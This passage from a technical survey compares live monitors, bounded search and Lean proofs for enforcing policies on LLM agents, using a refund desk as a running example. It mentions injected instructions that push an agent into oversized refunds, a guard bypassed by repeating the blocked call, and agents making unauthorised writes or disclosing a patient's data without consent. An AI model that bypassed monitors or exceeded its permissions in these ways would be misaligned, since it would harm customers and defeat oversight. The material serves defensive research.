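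*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the same assumption to analyse defences against injected instructions. Its proofs match each run of an agent with a run of a reference system that waits while the agent makes injected calls, and the two runs must involve the same secrets, actions and observations. The results apply to every model and to every parser (the code that extracts tool requests from the model's text) that produces only requests of a specified kind.

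### Proving that a policy keeps its promises

Tether's policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and calls that one rule allows can affect what another rule does later. Nobody could reliably tell by reading the policy whether some long sequence of permitted actions might leak a secret, so Sistla and colleagues state what the policy is supposed to achieve and prove that it does.

Tether traces each command an agent runs and infers a sequence of abstract actions, of 11 possible kinds, such as reading, copying and uploading. It also keeps a security label for every file. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far, takes the highest label of anything that has entered it. When the agent copies a file, the copy receives at least the original's label. The confidential inventory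 therefore stays at least Sensitive however many times it is copied, so one rule is enough to block its upload.

The statement to prove has this form:

∀ trace: ¬Bad(exec(S0, trace))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and exec gives the state that results when the trace runs under the policy from the starting state S0. One of the invariants is that Secret data never enters the agent's context. Here Bad means that the context's label is above Sensitive. The proof is by induction on the trace:

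- **Start:** the context's label is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
- **Step:** suppose this is still true after n actions. Only two kinds of action can raise the label: reading something and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both when the source is Secret. The new label is the higher of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive as well. The other nine kinds of action leave the context's label unchanged.

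The label is therefore at most Sensitive after any number of actions. But a label could be wrong, so the full theorem also covers the data itself. Its proof has to show that no sequence of permitted actions can move a secret into a file with a lower label and from there into the context.

Sistla and colleagues proved that seven such invariants hold for the policy over every finite sequence of permitted actions. For example, an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges, and Secret data can never leave the local network.

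An LLM drafted the proofs in Lean, which Agenra's developers also used. The result does not depend on the LLM's reliability, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects a faulty proof. If the LLM cannot prove an invariant, it looks for a counterexample within a search budget, and Lean can check that too. People still have to read the statement of each theorem, because the kernel does not check whether it expresses the right property. Even so, this approach weakens an old objection to proof, that finding invariants takes too much expert time. VeriSol's researchers had to write quantified invariants by hand, but a developer today can ask an LLM to try first.

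*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor applies its policies correctly, which is different from proving something about the policies themselves. The policies can refer to the past, for example by requiring that a customer has confirmed an exchange before the agent makes it. The paper defines the policies' meaning in temporal logic and proves in Lean that, for every possible history, the monitor allows a call exactly when that meaning permits it. The proof also covers errors. LeanGuard denies a call if any relevant rule fails to evaluate, whereas Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error.

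That theorem rules out bugs in the code that evaluates the rules, but not mistakes in the rules themselves. LeanGuard would enforce the shop's original refund table, including its fault. A proof of the kind in Tether would have failed on that table, and the shop would have learned of the fault before it paid anyone. A payment system would benefit from both kinds of proof.

### Proofs that rely on the model

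Some proofs about agents assume constraints on the model's behavior. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from VeriSol's developers) uses Lean to check workflows in which each step is a task for an LLM, such as finding the cause of a software bug or testing a fix. An LLM reads the instructions for each step and writes a contract stating what the step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks whether earlier steps supply everything that each later step needs.

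These proofs depend on an assumption called LLMExec. Whenever a step's requirements are met, the model can complete the step in a way that fulfils its contract. In symbols:

Π ⊨ pre → ∃Π′: Π′ = LLM(step, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post

Π and Π′ are the information available before and after the step, ⊨ means "satisfies", ∃ means "there exists", and pre and post are the two parts of the contract. The assumption is reasonable for finding gaps in a plan. In one workflow, a step had to check a fix using evidence from an earlier step, but each step started without the previous conversation, so the step never received the evidence and no model could have done it properly.

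Lean4Agent's assumption that agents follow their contracts excludes the case that matters most for security, in which an attacker makes an agent break its contract. For example, a contract might require the Clerk agent to file each refund for the price on the order. If an injected instruction makes it file a larger refund, the contract no longer holds, and neither does any conclusion that depends on it. A proof that lets the agent propose any action would still apply, but it can't establish that the agent will do anything useful, because the agent might never propose a helpful action. Lean4Agent's assumption makes it possible to reason about whether a task can succeed.

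Its experiments therefore measure task success rather than safety. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 40 workflows for each kind of task, and the researchers randomly chose three that passed Lean's checks and three that failed. Five other models then used the chosen workflows on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers.

| Task | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
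| Software problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| Questions about papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

With only three workflows in each group, the passing ones might have been better for unrelated reasons. Repairing faulty workflows provides stronger evidence. When the researchers fixed the fault Lean identified in one software workflow, by giving each step the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. A similar repair to a paper-reading workflow raised GLM-5's rate from 22% to 43%.

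The researchers also used records of failed runs to find the step where a contract had broken and rewrite that step's instructions. This solved a further 7.47% of the software problems on average. The method reran the revised workflow on the same problem, so part of that gain probably comes from another attempt with test results available.

The contracts were mostly accurate. In a manual review of 1,460 conditions, Wang, Huang and colleagues found 36 errors, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. Lean or another program could check 1,302 of the conditions during a run. The other 158, such as whether there was enough evidence that a fix was complete, required an LLM's judgement.

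### What the proofs take on trust

Critics object that such proofs cover the gate and not the world behind it. A theorem can establish that a monitor never allows an overpayment, but not that the bank sends the amount in the request or that the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Each system's trusted base shows how much remains outside its proof:

| System | What the proof establishes | Main parts of the trusted base |
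|---|---|---|
| VeriSol | The contract follows the workflow policy | The policy, the translation into Boogie, the verifier, the Solidity compiler and the blockchain |
| PocketFlow proof | The dispatch loop produces only permitted events | The policy, the link between modelled events and real effects, the code that turns model output into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler |
| Tether | The 24 rules keep seven invariants | The operating system's kernel, the tracing and isolation of commands, the network proxy, the inference of abstract actions, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
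| LeanGuard | Each decision matches the policy's formal meaning | The policy, the facts about the environment, and the routing of every consequential call through the monitor |
| Lean4Agent | The steps of the workflow fit together | The assumption that each model step can meet its contract, and the contracts that an LLM wrote |

The objection is correct, but it applies to every kind of check. A live monitor and a bounded search also depend on accurate facts and complete routing. A proof should be judged by what a developer has to trust with it and without it. In the first four systems, the developer does not have to trust the model. The parts they do have to trust are mostly ordinary software, which engineers can inspect, test and repair. Sistla and colleagues, for instance, used fuzzing rather than proof to check that Tether infers the right abstract action from every command. Fuzzing automatically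 generates many varied inputs and looks for wrong results. A flaw in this inference would undermine all seven invariants, even though the Lean proofs would remain valid.

Moon and Varshney also rely on complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well, so that the operating system blocks routes around the verified code.

The refund desk can reduce its trusted base in a similar way. The inductive argument covers only the six calls in the table, so an employee who corrected an Approved refund by hand could make the invariant false. If the shop adds the third candidate to the database as a constraint, the database will reject any edit that records more than the Supervisor approved, whoever makes it.

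A proof, like a search, covers only the results that the developer has modelled, so both can miss the lost reply from the bank. Once the developer adds that result to the model and counts all the money sent, the proof fails, as it should. It succeeds again if the gateway marks the refund as Paid before contacting the bank.

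## What each kind of check can establish in principle, and at what cost

A monitor checks one run, up to the current call. A bounded search covers many runs but only short ones, and a proof covers runs of every length. Whether checking one run, or only short runs, is enough depends on the rule. For several kinds of rule, computer scientists answered this question long before LLM agents existed.

### What a monitor can enforce

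The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system before a bad one. He showed that any such rule must meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a trace breaks the rule, every longer trace that starts the same way also breaks it.
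3. If an endless run breaks the rule, some finite part of it, counted from the start, already does.

The second condition is necessary because a run may end at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a violation on the assumption that later calls will repair it. The third ensures that there is a definite point at which the monitor can act. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that only watches and stops runs can enforce only safety properties. Most gateways deny a call and let the agent try another instead of ending the run, but Schneider found that this does not expand the set of enforceable rules.

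The rule "never pay before approval" meets the conditions because the first payment without an approval would permanently break it, and the gateway can deny that call.

A gateway that can only allow or deny calls cannot enforce the rule "Every approved refund is eventually paid." A run that ends after `file`, `review` and `approve` breaks this rule, but the same run followed by `pay` satisfies it. Denying `approve` would also block runs in which the refund would have been paid, and if the gateway allows `approve` and the Clerk then does nothing, there is no later call to deny.

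Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can deny the seller every action except providing that service, but the seller can still stop working. The refund desk could likewise deny all other calls until the Clerk has paid the latest approved refund. An agent would then have to pay that refund before doing anything else, but it could still leave the customer waiting by doing nothing. The desk could also never have two approved refunds open at once.

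A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Every refund gets a decision within five days" is a safety property, because a finite trace violates it once the fifth day has passed without a decision. A monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider notes that the same kind of limit becomes enforceable if it counts the system's steps instead of seconds, because the monitor can prevent further steps.

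Rules about secrecy fail the first condition. Whether an email reveals a confidential price can depend on what the agent would have written in another run, where the price was different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as "send nothing outside the company after reading the price list". The stricter rule also blocks harmless emails. FORGE's assumption that everything an agent writes depends on everything it has read has the same effect. Better engineering can therefore reduce these wrong denials but not eliminate them. A proof is less limited because it can compare runs.

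### Monitors that hold calls back or add their own

Schneider's result applies to monitors with limited powers. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) works out what edit automata can enforce when a run may never end.

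One definition of enforcement requires a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A sound monitor outputs only runs that obey the rule, and a transparent monitor leaves runs that already obey it effectively unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a success for almost any rule.

An edit automaton gets its power from reporting to the program that an action has succeeded while holding the action back. It releases the held actions once together they satisfy the rule. Databases handle transactions in a similar way, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that any run that does something must eventually write an audit entry, by holding every action back until the entry arrives.

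More generally, Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any "infinite renewal" property, provided that a run with no actions satisfies it and a program can decide whether any finite run does. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

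If the refund desk handled one refund at a time, "every approved refund is eventually paid" would qualify too. The monitor would hold back the approval until the Clerk requested the payment, then release both. If the Clerk never requested the payment, the monitor would never release the approval. The rule would still hold, because the refund was never approved, but the customer would not be paid.

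With overlapping refunds, even that stops working. Consider this run:

approve 1, approve 2, pay 1, approve 3, pay 2, approve 4, pay 3, …

Every refund gets paid, but after the first call at least one approved refund is always waiting. A monitor that waited until none were outstanding would hold back the whole run forever. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example for the rule that a program must eventually close whatever it opens. An edit automaton can enforce that rule for one resource but not for two.

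The desk's gateway could instead insert `pay` itself after each approval. This would change the order of calls in runs that were already good, but a shop would probably not mind. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, would then make the payment, which is often sensible when a step requires no judgement.

Holding calls back also fails when an action needs an outside system. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. A payment has the same problem, because only the bank can confirm whether it went through. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

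### Rights that can spread without limit

A search or a proof examines the system in advance, so it can address questions that a monitor of one run cannot. But some questions about permissions have no general method for answering them. One such question, studied in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), is whether a right can ever "leak", meaning that some sequence of permitted commands gives it to someone who did not have it. At the refund desk, the question might be whether a Clerk could ever gain the right to approve.

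They described permissions with an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

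Harrison and colleagues proved that the leak question is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape:

- **The tape:** each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- **The contents:** a subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that records the machine's internal state.
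- **The moves:** each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others. When the machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject.

A permission system can simulate a Turing machine so that a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it reaches that state, so none can determine for every permission system whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors elsewhere in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper, but the errors did not overturn this theorem.

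The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular systems, as Harrison and colleagues stress. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, users can create new users and files without limit. Only one command grants the right to read a file, whoever uses it must already have that right, and nobody has it at the start. "Nobody has the right to read any file" is therefore an inductive invariant, and checking each command once proves that the right never leaks. A search through every run could not finish, because there is always another user to create.

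Without commands that create subjects or objects, the leak question is decidable, because the matrix can take only a finite number of forms. Even with three agents, ten objects and four rights, though, there are 120 facts of the form "this agent has this right over this object", each true or false, which gives 2^120 possible matrices, or more than 10^36. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question without creation is complete for polynomial space, and every known general method for such complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

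The refund desk avoids most of this difficulty because no call changes anyone's permissions. It has two roles, six states and a fixed table, so a reader can see that a Clerk never gains the right to approve. The difficulty returns if agents can create other agents and pass rights to them freely. An operator could avoid it by keeping the roles fixed and letting each agent create only agents with its own role. A Clerk could then create any number of helpers, but none could approve a refund.

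### When a bounded search amounts to a proof

For any finite model, there is a length such that if no run up to that length breaks the rule, no run of any length does. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) calls this length a completeness threshold.

For a rule of the form "this never happens", the threshold depends only on the model's states and transitions. Each reachable state has a shortest route from the start, and the threshold is the length of the longest of these routes. Any reachable bad state can therefore be reached within that many steps.

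This threshold is four calls for the repaired refund table, so a search with k = 4 is a complete proof for that model. It was five for the original table, because the overpayment takes five calls to reach. A developer therefore has to work out the threshold again whenever the model changes.

A developer who does not know the threshold can keep raising the bound. According to *Bounded Model Checking* (2003), this procedure stops if the system has a violation, but it never stops by itself on a correct system. A search has the same limit when applied to the general leak question. Harrison and colleagues proved that no method can always answer that question, so no method can always calculate a sufficient bound, because a search up to that bound would give the answer.

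Even when a threshold exists, it may be too large to use. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts can have over a billion states, and the shortest route to one of them may pass through most of the others. Clarke and colleagues show that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the rule itself. They also show that the standard form of bounded search takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent grows exponentially with the size of the model's description.

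One way to finish sooner is k-induction, which Clarke and colleagues credit to Sheeran and others. The checker assumes that the rule has held for k snapshots in a row, not just in the current one, before it examines the next call. It checks the first few calls separately.

On the repaired refund table, ordinary induction needed a stronger invariant to exclude one unreachable snapshot, an Approved refund with $50 recorded and $40 approved. With k-induction at k = 2, ignoring denied calls because they change nothing, that snapshot could break the proof only if another snapshot came before it. No permitted call leads into it, so the proof succeeds with the rule alone. In larger models, k may need to be as high as the completeness threshold, and the method works only for rules that must hold in every state.

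Searches can also check "eventually" rules. A counterexample to such a rule is an endless run, but in a finite model it can take the form of a short path that ends in a loop. For "every approved refund is eventually paid", one counterexample is file, review, approve, and then a denied call that the agent repeats forever. For these rules, Clarke and colleagues' threshold is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice, which can be much greater than the threshold for a "never" rule. If a model has 100 states and one call can lead from any state to any other, the threshold is 99 calls for an "eventually" rule and 1 for a "never" rule.

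That counterexample exists however the shop writes its table, because the unconstrained agent model allows an agent that never requests `pay`. The rule is therefore false under that model, and no search or proof can establish it. To prove the rule, the shop would have to assume that the Clerk eventually requests each payment and that the bank eventually accepts it. Hu describes a weaker check that needs no such assumption. It requires that from every reachable state, some sequence of calls leads to a decision. The refund table passes this check, which shows that every refund can be finished, but not that every refund will be.

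### The three approaches compared

| | Live monitor | Bounded search | Proof for any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass means | This call breaks no encoded rule, given the run so far | No modelled run of up to k calls breaks the rule | No modelled run of any length breaks the rule |
| What a failure returns | A denied call, often with a reason | A sequence of calls that breaks the rule | A step that the prover could not justify, sometimes with a counterexample |
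| What someone must model | The rules, and the facts they refer to | The workflow, the possible tool results and the rule | The same as for a search, and usually an invariant |
| What the operator trusts | The monitor's code, its facts and the routing of every call | The search program, and the match between the model and the running system | The proof checker, and the match between the model and the running system |
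| Errors | Wrong denials; missed violations if a rule or fact is wrong or a call bypasses the monitor | Missed violations in longer runs or outside the model; false alarms | Failed proofs of true rules; missed violations outside the model |
| Main cost | A delay on each call, and tasks that fail after a denial | Computing time, which can rise steeply with k | The work of building the model and finding an invariant |

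A search and a proof both depend on the model matching the running system, and a monitor can help make it match. The proof about the repaired refund table assumes that only calls in the table take effect, that they happen one at a time and that each caller holds the stated role. An LLM guarantees none of this, but a gateway can enforce all three while the agent runs by denying any call outside the table, locking the refund's record during each call and reading the role from a signed token. The proof then applies to the desk itself, as long as the gateway works and no call can bypass it.

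The proof covers errors in the table, which the gateway's checks miss because a gateway that correctly enforced the original table would have allowed the overpayment. When a proof attempt fails, a bounded search may find a run that shows the shop what to repair.

The gateway can also test the invariant during a run. On the repaired desk, the recorded amount of an Approved refund should never exceed the approved sum, so comparing the two just before `pay` should be redundant. If the check fails, one of the proof's assumptions must be false, perhaps because an employee changed the amount by hand. The gateway then denies the payment, and the shop learns that its model no longer matches the desk.

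Operators can add monitors in the same way. Schneider points out that several monitors working together enforce all their rules, so the shop can write separate rules for roles, amounts and refund stages. But each new monitor can only reduce the number of permitted runs. If one required a finance check before the Supervisor's approval and another required the reverse order, the desk could obey both rules only by never paying a refund. Searching the combined rules can reveal such a conflict in advance, although Hu warns that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of policies.

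## Whether to track the whole workflow or guard only the consequential calls

Operators who put a monitor in front of an agent must decide how much of the agent's work it should follow. The monitor could check every step of the procedure, from identifying the customer to closing the case, or it could let the agent work in any order and check conditions only when a call changes something, such as by sending a payment. Of the monitors described earlier, Sapien checks every call against an expected sequence, while FORGE's email rule applies only when something leaves the company. Two papers from 2026 tested these approaches on customer-service agents and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

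### PolicyGuide: following every step

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, argue for tracking. In their system, PolicyGuide, an LLM first turns a company's written policy into a graph whose nodes are steps, such as identifying the customer, checking a bill or authorising a payment. The graph for a telecom company has 127 nodes. A second LLM, the verifier, then runs each time the customer sends a message, before the agent replies:

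1. It lists the customer's open requests, since one conversation may contain several.
2. For each request, it starts at the last recorded node and checks whether the conversation satisfies that node's condition.
3. It moves past every satisfied node and stops at the first unsatisfied one.
4. It writes guidance for the agent that names the missing step, such as looking up the customer's account.

PolicyGuide uses ordinary code to store each request's position in the workflow, so progress does not depend on an LLM's memory. Its verifier accepts the customer's statements about their own choices and consent, but accepts other facts only once a tool has confirmed them. If the agent attempts a write (a call that changes data) before the workflow authorises it, PolicyGuide blocks the call and runs the verifier again.

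The argument for tracking the whole workflow is that an agent can break a policy long before it makes a write call. Kang and colleagues call a partial run valid if some way of continuing it would still comply with the policy. The first deviation is the agent's action that makes compliance impossible. They prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every possible first deviation. Suppose a phone company requires its agent to diagnose a fault before telling the customer to reset the phone's settings. The customer performs the reset, so the agent may never make a write call, in which case a guard that checks only write calls would never run.

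Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-Bench with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. A task counted as passed only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. They compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with their earlier system, PolicyGuard. In PolicyGuard, an LLM reads the conversation and checks each proposed write but does not track the steps before it.

| Domain | Share of rules that fix an order | Unguarded agent | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
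|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Tracking made a large difference only in telecom, where more than half the rules require one action to follow the outcome of another. In the other two domains, the gap between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard could be due to chance.

The separate verifier and the graph both contributed to PolicyGuide's pass rate, which was 67.5% on a subset of 40 telecom tasks. The rate was 32.5% when the researchers removed the verifier and put the same graph in the agent's prompt, and 35.0% when they kept the verifier but gave it the plain policy text instead of the graph.

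Another test used 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers made false claims to obtain changes they were not entitled to. The customers succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against the unguarded agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

Two of the researchers checked the order of steps directly by writing ordering rules for the telecom tasks and applying them to 160 runs of each system. PolicyGuide reached the right result in the right order in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the unguarded agent and 13.1% for PolicyGuard. Of PolicyGuide's 142 successful runs, 52 still broke at least one ordering rule.

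PolicyGuide's block on writes is also easy to bypass, because it stops only the first unauthorised write after each customer message. This limit prevents a verifier error from trapping the agent in a loop. In a stress test, the researchers forced the agent to repeat the blocked call immediately, and the call went through in all 13 cases. An agent with access to payments would need a stricter control in addition to PolicyGuide. The verifier adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task, and conversations take more than five times as long.

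### Declarative Skills: guarding the writes

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, found that tracking the workflow did more harm than good. They used 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to follow procedures scattered across 698 documents and must verify the customer's identity before it changes anything. With each of five models, they compared three agents:

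- **The baseline** has only the benchmark's standard instructions.
- **The skill-file agent** also has three text files in its prompt, which explain banking procedures, how to handle a conversation and how to search the documents.
- **The state-machine agent** runs under code that moves it through phases such as triage, verification, planning and execution. Each phase offers only some of the tools.

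Each agent did the tasks once with the necessary documents in its prompt and once with a search tool. Across all conditions, the state-machine agent completed 46 tasks that the baseline failed and failed 132 that the baseline completed. The skill-file agent had 73 such gains and 71 losses. Its gains outnumbered its losses when it had to search (37 to 22), but not when it had the documents in its prompt (36 to 49). Lim and colleagues infer that written procedures help mainly when the agent lacks the information they contain.

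The state machine did not reliably prevent unauthorised writes either. Its code checked the customer's identity on entry to the execution phase, so if the code misjudged the phase, the agent could write without passing the check. With one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the share of tasks with an unauthorised write rose from 2.1% to 9.5% when the agent had to search.

Lim and colleagues then attached the identity rule to the write tools themselves. Their gate intercepts any write that comes before a successful identity check and asks the agent to verify the customer first. Otherwise the agent is free to work as it likes. They tested the gate with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and the documents supplied:

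| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.2% | 4.3% | $0.009 |
| Skill files | 48.4% | 5.4% | $0.012 |
| State machine | 20.0% | 4.4% | $0.016 |
| Gate on write tools | 49.0% | 0.0% | $0.022 |

The zero follows from the gate's design, so the more useful finding is that the gate did not reduce the number of completed tasks, although this was tested with only one model and one attempt at each task.

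The paper recommends enforcing such preconditions at the tools and trying a skill file before building a state machine. Skill files take little effort to write and maintain, but they are not a security control. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the documents supplied, they cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised write from 41.7% to 15.6%, which is still more than any bank could accept. Completed tasks also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. With the state machine, the share of tasks with an unauthorised write was 11.7%, but the agent completed only 5.3% of tasks.

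### What the two papers measured

The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different designs in different ways:

| | PolicyGuide | Declarative Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Right result in all four attempts | Right result in one attempt |
| Compliance | Every applicable telecom step in the right order | Identity verified before any write |
| Workflow tracker | A separate LLM with a detailed graph, which mostly advises the agent | Code with a few general phases, which restricts the agent's tools |
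| Guard on writes | An LLM that reads the conversation; on airline tasks, also a guard written in code | Code that checks one fact |

The simulated customers also differed, which can change the results considerably. Lim and colleagues tested the same baseline agent, running Qwen3.5-Flash, with two different LLMs playing the customer. The rate of unauthorised writes was 32.0% with the weaker LLM and 10.4% with the stronger one.

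Their results therefore count against a coarse state machine that takes tools away from the agent, but they did not test a detailed tracker that gives advice. Kang and colleagues tested one guard that enforces its rules in code, ToolGuard, but only on the airline tasks. ToolGuard passed 52.0% of them and PolicyGuide passed 62.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. The team did not run ToolGuard on the telecom tasks, where tracking helped most.

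The findings are consistent where they overlap. PolicyGuard's improvement on airline tasks came from refusing forbidden changes. With it, the agent refused in all four attempts on 100% of the relevant tasks, up from 75% without a guard, compared with 91.7% for PolicyGuide. But on airline tasks that required a permitted change, PolicyGuard passed 19.2%, the same as the unguarded agent, while PolicyGuide passed 34.6%. A guard on writes can stop a forbidden change, but the agent still has to work out how to make a correct one, and a tracker can help with that.

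### AgentLTL: scoring the order of calls

An operator who wants to know whether an agent follows a procedure needs a way to measure it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about traces, based on temporal logic. The same rules can score a finished run, block calls during a run, or provide a reward for training a model. One kind of rule concerns which of two tools the agent used first. For the refund desk, it could be:

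`Before(approve, pay)`

This holds if first(approve) < first(pay), where "first" gives the position of a tool's first call in the trace, counting from 0. If either tool is missing from the trace, the rule is false. Take the run in which the shop overpaid:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | file, $40 | review | approve | edit_amount, $50 | pay, $50 |

Here first(approve) is 2 and first(pay) is 4, so the rule, which checks only the order of the calls, holds even though the customer received $10 too much. To catch the error, the shop would need another rule that compares the amounts, which AgentLTL lets developers write as a custom function.

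The rule also fails on a run that it should accept. If the Supervisor rejects the claim, the trace is file, review, reject. Neither approve nor pay appears, so `Before` is false. The shop should instead write:

`¬Called(pay) ∨ Before(approve, pay)`

This means either nobody called pay or the first approval came before the first payment. During a run, AgentLTL checks a proposed call by adding it to the trace. If the Clerk proposes pay straight after review, any later approval would come too late, so AgentLTL can block the call.

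A run's compliance score is the share of its rules that it satisfies, weighted by importance:

score = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez give a weight of 4 to the overall order of calls and 1 to the exact arguments, so that one arithmetic mistake does not greatly lower the score of an otherwise correct run. A payment desk would want roughly the opposite weights. With one rule of each kind, the run that overpaid would score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, while a run that paid the right amount but swapped two required lookups would score 0.2.

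The benchmark for AgentLTL consists of artificial arithmetic procedures with 2 to 50 required calls. In the main blocking mode, AgentLTL stops a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This raised the average compliance score for five of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which already scored well. In a stricter mode that ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than they had with no enforcement because they had no chance to recover.

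The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. Because the reward combined three measures, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the compliance score.

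### Wrong order or wrong write

The choice depends largely on where the harm comes from. A guard on writes is enough if the harm comes from the final write, but the monitor has to follow the steps if doing them in the wrong order is itself harmful.

Agents often break procedure, even in runs that end well. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used an LLM to judge runs that τ-bench had scored as successes, and found violations in 27–78% of them. But the violations vary widely in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings. The paper's checking tool marked the agent down for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense, for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and for not looking up the bookings again. Only the missing lookup could have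 mattered, if a cancellation had silently failed.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides better evidence about harm. It tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. Of 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 broke a rule. In 164 of these, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic he had never authorised.

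A guard could prevent this by checking, before each disclosure, that the patient has agreed to that recipient. The benchmark's code makes such checks at each action. But the guard would have to treat any message that reveals personal data as a consequential call, because a rule that covered only writes to the agent's own records would miss it.

Another of the benchmark's results supports tracking the whole workflow. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route for each case, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Real operators would rarely have a complete solution in advance, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what guidance can achieve. Still, 71% of the incomplete runs in the main test ended because the agent stopped too early, which a guard on writes cannot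 prevent.

Strict ordering can also block legitimate work, but the evidence on how often is only indirect. In AgentLTL's benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied 15.3% of the rules about the full order of calls, yet 94.4% of its answers were correct. Elkoussy and Perez note that models sometimes run calls in parallel when the procedure lists them one after another. That may be harmless for arithmetic, but a monitor that enforced the listed order would still stop it. In ten of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom runs, the verifier made a different kind of mistake by sending the customer to a human although the policy offered a repair. To decide whether to enforce a strict order in a particular workflow, an operator could replay past cases that staff handled correctly and count how many it would have blocked.

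### A refund with the facts out of order

Suppose the refund desk's procedure is to identify the customer, find the order, ask what went wrong, read out the refund amount and get the customer's agreement, and then file the refund. A customer begins: "The kettle was broken. Yes, I agree to a $40 refund. It's order 12." They have given the reason, their agreement and the order number, but have not identified themselves.

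With a tracker like PolicyGuide, the verifier stops at the first step and advises the agent to identify the customer. Once the agent has looked up the account and the order, the verifier can move past several steps in one check, because the reason and the order number are already in the conversation and the customer doesn't have to repeat them. The $40 counts only after the lookup confirms the price. If the graph requires the customer to agree after hearing the amount from the agent, the agent has to ask again, which is sensible if the kettle actually cost $35 but unnecessary if the customer was right. A cruder state machine that accepted each fact only in its own phase would make the customer start over.

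With a guard on writes, the agent can collect the facts in any order. When it proposes `file`, the gateway checks that the customer has been identified, that order 12 belongs to them, that the amount is no more than the price and that they have agreed to it. If the agent files too early, the gateway denies the call and reports which fact is missing. The customer's agreement is the hardest condition to check in code, because the customer gives it in a chat message. The shop could add a confirmation button that records the agreed amount.

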